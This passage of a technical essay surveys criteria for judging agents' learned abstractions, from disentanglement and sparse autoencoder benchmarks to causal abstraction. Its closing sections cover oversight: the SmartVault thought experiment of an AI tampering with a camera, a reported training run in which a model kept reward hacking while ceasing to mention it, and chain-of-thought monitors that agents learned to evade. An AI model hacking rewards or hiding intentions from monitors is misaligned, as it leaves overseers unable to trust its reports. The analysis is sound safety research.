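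Labels can affect performance when an agent treats the parts of its code separately. If a person is behind the door, *wait* changes one bit of the plain code but all three bits of the recoded one. A symbolic planner needs one precondition for *open* ("key held") with the plain code, but it has to cover two cases with the recoded bits. A neural network might also need more data to learn the recoded version. This is a reason to expect some link between disentanglement and learning speed, but the link depends on the learner and isn't a property of the grouping.

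Disentanglement doesn't guarantee good planning either. An agent that stores the wall colour in one bit and the person in another has a perfectly disentangled code by Eastwood and Williams's score, but still loses 0.9 on the original task.

### Good predictions from a bad abstraction

Many learning agents judge an abstraction by how well it predicts what comes next. In the door problem, an agent that used this criterion and could record only one fact would record the wall colour, which is useless, rather than the state of the door. Suppose all 16 states are equally likely and the agent fetches, opens or waits at random. The current wall colour then gives 1 bit of information about the next one. The current state of the door, together with the action, gives only about 0.81 bits about its next state, because opening sometimes fails.

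Scoring candidates by how well they predict their own labels can favour a wrong merge, as *What Information Buys in Active Inference* proves with a world of four states:

- From the start, either action leads to state A or state B with equal probability.
- In A, the first action has a small chance of reaching a rewarding state, where the agent then stays. In B, only the second action does.
- Every other move leads to A or B at random.

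The true abstraction keeps A and B apart, while a rival merges them. The agent scores each abstraction by the probability it assigns to the sequence of labels it produces. The true abstraction loses about 1 bit of log-probability each time the next label is equally likely to be A or B, while the rival loses almost none because its next label is nearly always "A or B". Whatever policy the agent follows, the wrong abstraction's guaranteed lead grows by about 0.63 bits per episode in the long run.

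Adding reward predictions to the score doesn't help, because both candidates predict the rewards exactly. More experience doesn't help either. An agent that acts through the merged state is equally likely to be in A or B at every step, so any action it picks is right half the time. Its labels behave exactly as if the merged state were a state of an MDP, so the agent can never detect the mistake from them. The total reward it loses grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

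This does not contradict the guarantee for bisimulation, although that is also a condition about predicting abstract states. The score measures how easy the agent's labels are to predict, whereas the guarantee requires that knowing the detailed state not improve the prediction. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) describes an abstraction as self-predictive if, given the abstract state and the action, the detailed history does not improve the prediction of the next abstract state. Together with exact reward predictions, this is the bisimulation condition. The merged state fails it, because knowing whether the agent is in A or B determines which action can reach the reward, and so improves the prediction. The score does not detect this failure because the agent's labels show only the average over A and B.

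The paper examines three other targets:

- *The full observation.* All candidates now have to predict the same thing. An agent that weights the candidates by their past success predicts almost as well as one that knows the true abstraction. With two candidates, the extra cost is at most 1 bit over the whole run. However, an agent that also seeks information about what each abstract state looks like may prefer a worse action simply because it leads to many different-looking states. In the paper's example, with 1,002 states and a low weight on reward, such an agent loses at least 250 times the difference in value between the two actions over its first 500 episodes.
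- *The mutual information between successive labels.* This score never ranks a coarser version of the true abstraction above the true one, because merging labels can't add information. But it still rewards irrelevant detail that is easy to predict. In the door problem with random actions, the three-way grouping scores about 1.38 bits, and adding the wall colour raises the score to 2.38. The paper knows of no guarantee about reward for this method.
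- *The value of actions.* All candidates again share a target. This is the remedy with a proven bound on lost reward, which also requires rewards to depend only on the true abstraction's states.

### When one criterion guarantees another

The table collects the main relations between the criteria.

| If an abstraction… | …does it follow that… | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| is a bisimulation | planning with it finds an optimal policy? | Yes, for the rewards and actions that define it |
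| has no value loss | planning with it finds an optimal policy? | No. In the two-corridor problem, the planner goes the wrong way |
| has sound abstract actions | plans that solve the abstract problem work in the real one? | Yes |
| uses the fewest bits without value loss | it works on the next task? | Only if the next task needs no other facts |
| predicts its own labels well | it separates states that need different actions? | No, unless the detailed state could not improve the predictions and the rewards are also exact |
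| supports planning and transfer | its parts match separate facts? | No. The recoded bits are a counterexample |
| has parts that match separate facts | it supports planning? | No. The agent might store only the wall and the person |
| is a natural latent | it is useful for acting? | No. The wall colour can be one |
| is more similar to human judgements | it learns better from few examples? | Not always. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found a U-shaped relation |

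Compression and planning agree if the distortion measures lost reward and the task never changes. Compression also helps transfer when the discarded detail is irrelevant to every task, like the colour and counter in Walsh and colleagues' grid. It hurts when it removes something the agent needs, as when compressing a robot's seeds made valid skills rarer.

Other criteria agree when the learner has extra information. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to choose a disentangled model without knowing the true factors. But *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) found that models became more disentangled under weak supervision, where the learner gets partial hints instead of full labels. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, could then identify the better models.

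Criteria can also agree empirically. *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measured several properties of agents' representations and found a strong correlation between diversity, which concerns how distinctly a representation treats different states, and complexity reduction, which concerns how much it simplifies what the agent has to learn. The paper suggests that tracking either property should help predict transfer to dissimilar tasks. Unlike the guarantee for bisimulation, this correlation might not hold for a different kind of network or task.

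### Scores that share a name

Two scores can disagree even when both are meant to measure the same quality. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of such scores, reports that an earlier large study found five of six disentanglement scores correlated with one another on a data set of simple shapes, but only mildly on more realistic ones. Even scores that correlate don't always select the same model.

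*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) isolates one cause of disagreement. In its experiment, one factor was a function of another, so a code could omit it without losing any information. When the code did so, prediction accuracy and Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score correctly stayed near 1, but the mutual information gap wrongly fell. Another common score, the mean correlation coefficient, stayed at 1 even when the code dropped factors that could not be recovered from the rest, so it failed to detect a real loss of information.

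### Do better scores mean more useful features?

The largest tests of agreement concern sparse autoencoders. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 autoencoders of seven types on eight measures. More accurate reconstruction with few active features did not reliably bring better results on the other measures, although researchers often treat it as progress in general.

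The clearest case was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns features at several levels of detail at once. It reconstructed the model's activity slightly less accurately than the best autoencoder types, but it came first on five of the eight measures over the usual range of sparsity. One of these tests whether changing features can alter one fact without altering related ones, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language.

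As autoencoders grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, reconstruction and interpretability generally improved, but most types of autoencoder became worse at keeping concepts separate. One reason is absorption. For example, a feature for words that start with S might respond to 95% of them and miss the rest because more specific features respond to those words instead. Features were often easier to interpret when few were active at once, but having more active improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. Karvonen and colleagues therefore argue against combining the measures into a single score, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

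More training data can produce a similar conflict. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), giving one autoencoder ten times as much data raised its reconstruction score from 0.972 to 0.977 and its interpretability score from 0.659 to 0.671, but lowered its score for avoiding absorption from 0.89 to 0.81. The paper also concludes that autoencoders can perform similarly without containing the same features.

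Some of the disagreement comes from faults in the measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of them and advises against using two. The first checks whether removing a few features can stop a classifier from using an unwanted cue, such as a person's gender when the task is to identify their profession. On artificial data with known features, it ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones. The second often gave an autoencoder lower scores the longer it trained. Both are among the five measures on which Matryoshka came first, so its advantage rests on the other three.

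Chanin also compared how different measures rank the same autoencoders. For four very different autoencoders, the rank correlation between measures was 0.44, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For four variants of the same design, it was 0.08, which is more worrying because researchers usually have to choose between such close variants. But the measures were noisy. On many of them, a different variant scored best in each of three training runs. Such noise can hide a real relation between two qualities, so the low correlation doesn't show that the qualities conflict.

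Probing tests whether a few features are enough to detect a known concept. Its scores tracked the true quality of the artificial autoencoders fairly well, but stopped distinguishing between them long before they were perfect. With 16 features per concept, nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 99%, even though the average match between its features and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

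Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared interpretability with a practical use. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and measured two things:

- *Interpretability*: A language model describes a feature and then predicts which new texts will activate it. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.
- *Steering*: The researchers amplify a feature while the model writes. A judge, also a language model, then rates whether the text expresses the concept, follows the instructions and reads fluently.

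The interpretability and steering scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.30, so in a random pair of autoencoders, the more interpretable one also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among autoencoders with about 50 active features and was not detectable among those with about 520 or 820.

Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the model's predictions of the next word. Average steering scores rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, out of a possible 2. Interpretability had no detectable relation to each autoencoder's percentage improvement (−0.07, 95% interval −0.20 to 0.07). The researchers conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the best steering features. But the percentage improvement tends to be smaller for an autoencoder that already steered well, so final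 scores may still rise with interpretability.

How well one score can substitute for another may also depend on the quality of the autoencoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examined two small autoencoders with 128 features each. It compared how closely a feature matched the intended direction with how specific the effect of removing it was. The correlation was 0.86 in the better autoencoder and 0.47 in the worse one. These figures are rough because they come from only 21 and 18 comparisons, but they suggest that the geometric score, which is easier to compute, is least informative for poor autoencoders, which testers most need to detect.

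## Which criteria matter to someone overseeing the agent?

Overseers have to use an agent's abstractions for several tasks that the agent never performs. They ask questions the agent was not trained to answer, and they set goals and limits in terms it can act on. They also need to notice when the agent's concepts change, and to judge whether a description of its reasoning reflects what drives its decisions. Value loss and compression, which matter most to the agent, measure very little of what overseers need for these tasks.

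### Getting answers out of the agent

An agent can answer an overseer's question only if it has kept the answer somewhere. A low rate makes this less likely. The three-way grouping, for example, drops the information about the person behind the door. Informativeness in Eastwood and Williams's sense helps here, if it is measured for the facts the overseer cares about. Good transfer across varied tasks is indirect evidence of informativeness, because an agent that transfers well must have kept facts that any single task would have let it drop.

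Getting the answer out is harder. Theory guarantees that a translation exists for natural latents, but somebody still has to find it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that an AI system controls to protect a diamond. A trained predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each of many sequences of actions the system considers, and the system carries out one whose forecast looks good to people.

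Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can look as good as one that protects the diamond. But the predictor must represent the tampering in some form, or it couldn't forecast what the camera shows afterwards.

An obvious remedy is to train a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, such as ones where a weak AI runs the vault and tampers clumsily. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both get all of these right:

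- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack".
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions, and reports that.

The human simulator and the direct translator have the same training loss if all the training answers are correct. They differ only when the video misleads people, which is when the overseer needs the answer. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training examples, training favors the wrong one, because the human simulator reproduces all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 990.

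This shows only that the training strategy can fail. Christiano and colleagues look for a strategy that survives every counterexample they can think of, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. The direct translator might be easier to learn, because the predictor has already worked out what is going on. They also examined penalties meant to favour the direct translator, but concluded that these were not enough.

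Similarity to human judgements is a flawed criterion because the human simulator would agree perfectly with people about a video that fools everyone. For questions about what people can't see, the overseer needs answers that match the facts. Testers can check this only where they know the facts some other way, such as when they moved the diamond themselves. Even then, the reporter might learn to predict what those testers believe. Natural language autoencoders don't rely on human answers, because their descriptions are scored on reconstruction, but they still produce false statements.

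### Setting goals and limits

Suppose an overseer forbids a robot to press a button from the right. The planner can follow this rule only if it has a symbol for the forbidden situation and correctly predicts which plans lead to it. Konidaris and colleagues' "suitable" models don't guarantee this, because they may leave out which side of the button the hand stops on. The overseer needs a sound model, at least for the facts that the overseer's rules involve.

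If the planner treats a long skill, such as "get through the door", as a single move, it considers only the situations before and after. It can't enforce a limit on what happens in between, so someone has to build that limit into the skill.

Disentanglement makes limits easier to write, because a rule about the key then needs to mention only one bit. An overseer can still write the rule for a mixed code, so the main benefit is a lower risk of mistakes.

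Accurate grounding matters more, because a planner's search can lead it to the errors. Suppose it compares 1,000 routes, and the 200 fastest pass through crowds. A symbol for "crowded" flags 198 of these and misses two. Only 0.2% of the routes are mislabeled, but the planner will choose one of them because it is the fastest route that appears clear. The SmartVault has the same weakness, since a search for good-looking videos can find ones where the camera is wrong. Average accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a limit will hold. A better test is to run the planner and check the plans it chooses.

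### When the agent replaces its model

A person can write a goal by hand only in terms of a model they understand. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) points out that programmers are likely to understand a model they designed, but not one the agent learned. He therefore considers an agent that starts with an understandable model and later replaces it.

In one of De Blanc's examples, the agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches from classical to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, in which case the old goal no longer determines which states are better. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

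An agent could avoid the crisis by defining its goals in terms of its sensor readings, which keep the same form when its model of the world changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the world itself, and an agent may manipulate any signal used as a proxy for it.

His alternative is to translate the goal. Both models have a finite number of hidden states, and they share the same actions and sensor readings. For each action x, the matrices T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ contain the transition probabilities in the old and new models. A₀ and A₁ contain the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The method looks for two translations, F from new states to old ones and G from old to new, that minimise

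$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x\,\|\,G\,T_0^xF\big)+D\big(A_1\,\|\,A_0F\big)+\sum_x D\big(T_0^x\,\|\,F\,T_1^xG\big)+D\big(A_0\,\|\,A_1G\big)$$

D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns of two matrices. For the first term, the agent translates a new state into the old model, takes the action there and translates the result back. The term is small if this predicts nearly the same outcome as the new model. The third term is the same test in the other direction, and the other two compare predicted sensor readings. The method is an approximate version of bisimulation between two models. Each new state then gets the average old value of the states that F assigns to it.

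De Blanc tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent at first models the corridor as four squares, then discovers that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The last column of the table applies his translation to a different goal.

| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal is old square 4 | Value if the goal is old square 3 |
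|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over as hoped. The other goal is less clear, because old square 3 was both third from the left and second from the right. The translation treats it as second from the right and sends the agent to new square 4. That may not be what the overseer meant, and neither model contains the information needed to tell.

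De Blanc says that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds at the ends of the corridor, but new square 3 comes back as itself only 28% of the time. He also calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Even on the corridor, his search found several local optima, and he reported the best of ten runs. The translated goal also leaves out anything the old one left out. If the old model had no variable for people, adding one to the new model doesn't make the goal account for their safety.

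An overseer has to notice that the model has changed before they can correct a translation, and the agent's return may not reveal the change. Suppose a warehouse robot's symbol for "fragile" shifts from meaning "thin-walled" to meaning "transparent". If all the thin-walled goods are glass, its return stays the same until someone delivers porcelain. The relevant criterion is whether successive versions of the agent agree, which researchers also check between separately trained networks. An overseer could have each version sort a fixed set of varied objects, including porcelain, and compare the results.

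People's labels for an agent's features may no longer fit after retraining. When Gerasimov and colleagues changed only the random seed, their sparse autoencoders learned partly different features. Those runs all started from scratch, though, so features may be more stable when training continues from an existing version.

### Does a description reflect what drives the decisions?

Probes, disentanglement scores and similarity scores measure what information a representation contains, not whether the agent uses it. To test that, someone has to change the information and see whether the agent acts differently. Chittepu and colleagues hid parts of their agents' memory and found that flags the agents never mentioned were essential.

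Causal abstraction gives the overseer a precise way to test a simple high-level account of the agent. The overseer proposes the account, swaps an internal value between two runs, and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes as the account predicts.

Suppose the account is that an agent at a door stores two facts, "door open" and "key held", and chooses its action from them. The agent really stores "door open" in its first bit, while its second bit is true when exactly one of the two facts is true. It acts perfectly, so the account predicts its action correctly in all four states. The test of whether the second bit means "key held" goes as follows:

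1. Put the agent in one state, the source, and record its second bit.
2. Put it in another state, the base, overwrite its second bit with the recorded one, and see what it does.
3. In the account, replace the base's value of "key held" with the source's value, and work out the action.
4. Compare the two actions.

When the door is closed in the base state, the results are:

| Source state | Second bit | Account predicts | Agent does |
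|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, no key | 0 | Fetch key | Fetch key |
| Closed, key held | 1 | Open | Open |
| Open, no key | 1 | Fetch key | Open |
| Open, key held | 0 | Open | Fetch key |

The four possible base states and four possible sources make 16 pairs. In the eight pairs where the base state has an open door, the agent walks whatever the second bit is, as the account predicts. The account is also right in four of the other eight. The share of correct predictions, called the interchange intervention accuracy, is therefore 12/16, or 75%.

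A bit that the agent never uses would get the same score, so the score is informative only when compared with a baseline like this one. Swapping the unused bit would change nothing, so the account would be right in all eight open-door pairs and in the four closed-door pairs where base and source match on the key.

Networks rarely keep a variable in a single unit. A method by Geiger and colleagues therefore applies a reversible function, the alignment map, to the network's internal state, swaps part of the result, and then reverses the function. They train the map to maximize the score. At the door, a suitable map replaces the second bit with whether exactly one of the two stored bits is true. This recovers "key held", and the score rises to 100%. One short rule was enough, so the agent seems to use the key in its decisions.

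### Maps that can fit anything

With a complicated enough map, a perfect score means very little. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that some alignment map gives a perfect score for any network and any algorithm, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different internal states, in every layer.
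- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Because each input leaves a distinct trace, a map can act as a lookup table that identifies the input and attaches whatever value the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, it can pick an internal state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The account then fits perfectly, but only because the map supplies the computation.

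The researchers then showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a task in which the model reads a sentence about one person giving something to another and has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, the order of the names. With a flexible map, the score was 100% even for models with random weights. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which never learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

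Flexible maps also removed a difference between layers in a small network that judged whether two pairs of inputs were both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the internal state, the score dropped in the third layer, as if the relevant variables had become harder to find. With the flexible map, all layers scored almost perfectly. But one algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their flexible map was still too small for it, so training may not find a perfect map even when one exists.

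The best reply comes from one of their own experiments, in which the learned map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A map that works only for familiar names has memorised them, and testing on unfamiliar cases can reveal this. But in the main experiments, maps generalised to new sentences, so the test cases have to differ from the training cases in the right way.

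Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest model, the linear score rose roughly as the model learned the task, which is how a faithful measure should behave. But there is growing evidence that networks encode some information in non-linear ways, which a linear map would miss. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests the maps had learned part of the task. Wu and colleagues and Jørgensen and colleagues have answered some other criticisms of causal abstraction, but their replies predate this theorem.

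Researchers could also report the map's complexity along with its score. Sutter and colleagues note that the same debate arose over probes and was never settled, and they recommend deciding case by case. An overseer should want to see at least the map's score on unfamiliar cases and the score the same kind of map gets on a random network. Description length doesn't help in getting answers out of an agent, but it is useful here because it limits how much of the computation the map itself can do.

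### When a criterion becomes a training target

If a criterion identifies abstractions that people can oversee, developers may be tempted to train agents to score well on it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally did something similar. A penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

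Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs track the true number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

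This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. Two runs are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

A little pressure of this kind can help. *CoT Monitoring* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, found that one language model could detect reward hacking by reading the written reasoning of a stronger one. Adding this monitor to the training reward made agents more capable and better behaved, as long as the optimisation was light. But under enough pressure, the agents learned to hide their intentions. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz therefore argues that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour. A compromise is difficult because the monitor's score improves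 whether the agent has stopped cheating or only stopped mentioning it, so developers can't use the score to decide when to stop adding pressure.

Some criteria for judging abstractions are easier to fake than others. Just as a model can change what it writes without changing what it does, an agent trained to let a probe detect "key held" could add a bit for the key that its decisions ignore. The probe would then succeed, and a disentanglement score might rise. Value loss and success on new tasks are harder to fake because they depend on the decisions themselves, although an agent can still become too specialised in the test tasks.

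Google's run also rewarded shortcuts but penalised mentioning them, which encouraged the agent to hide them. That conflict is often absent elsewhere. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained vision models to match human similarity judgements, hiding how the models grouped lizards would not have improved their training scores, and many of the models became better at other tasks. The analogy is therefore strongest when a criterion would reveal something that the reward encourages. The overseer should then keep at least one measure out of training, preferably one that intervenes on the agent's internal values.

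### Is it enough to test behaviour?

Overseers can test an agent's behaviour, which is what causes harm, without a translation or an alignment map. If they could rely on these tests, all of this work on concepts would be unnecessary. Behavioural tests can even support claims about hidden intentions. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, tests whether models can get around oversight and reason about their own situation. It argues that a model that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully against its developers, whatever concepts it has, but this argument no longer applies once models pass.

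Testing is also weak evidence about rare failures. If an agent passes all of n independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 passed tests, the rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, or about 1,000 failures in a million decisions. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the agent doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

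The case for shared concepts rests on situations where people can't tell good behaviour from bad. In the SmartVault, a theft with a tampered camera passes every test that relies on the camera. Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors, but they don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than an AI system can find ways to fool them. They would rather ask the system whether the video shows what is really happening.

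The two positions are closer than they seem, because an overseer doesn't need to share all of an agent's concepts. In the SmartVault, an overseer can reject a plan after getting an honest "no" to the question about the diamond, without understanding how the tampering worked. When people can check the outcome themselves, as when a robot stacks blocks, testing behaviour may be enough, and it doesn't matter how the agent groups the blocks. But the overseer needs a reliable translation of the few concepts used in the goals and limits, such as whether the diamond is there or whether a person is in the way, if the agent can affect the evidence.
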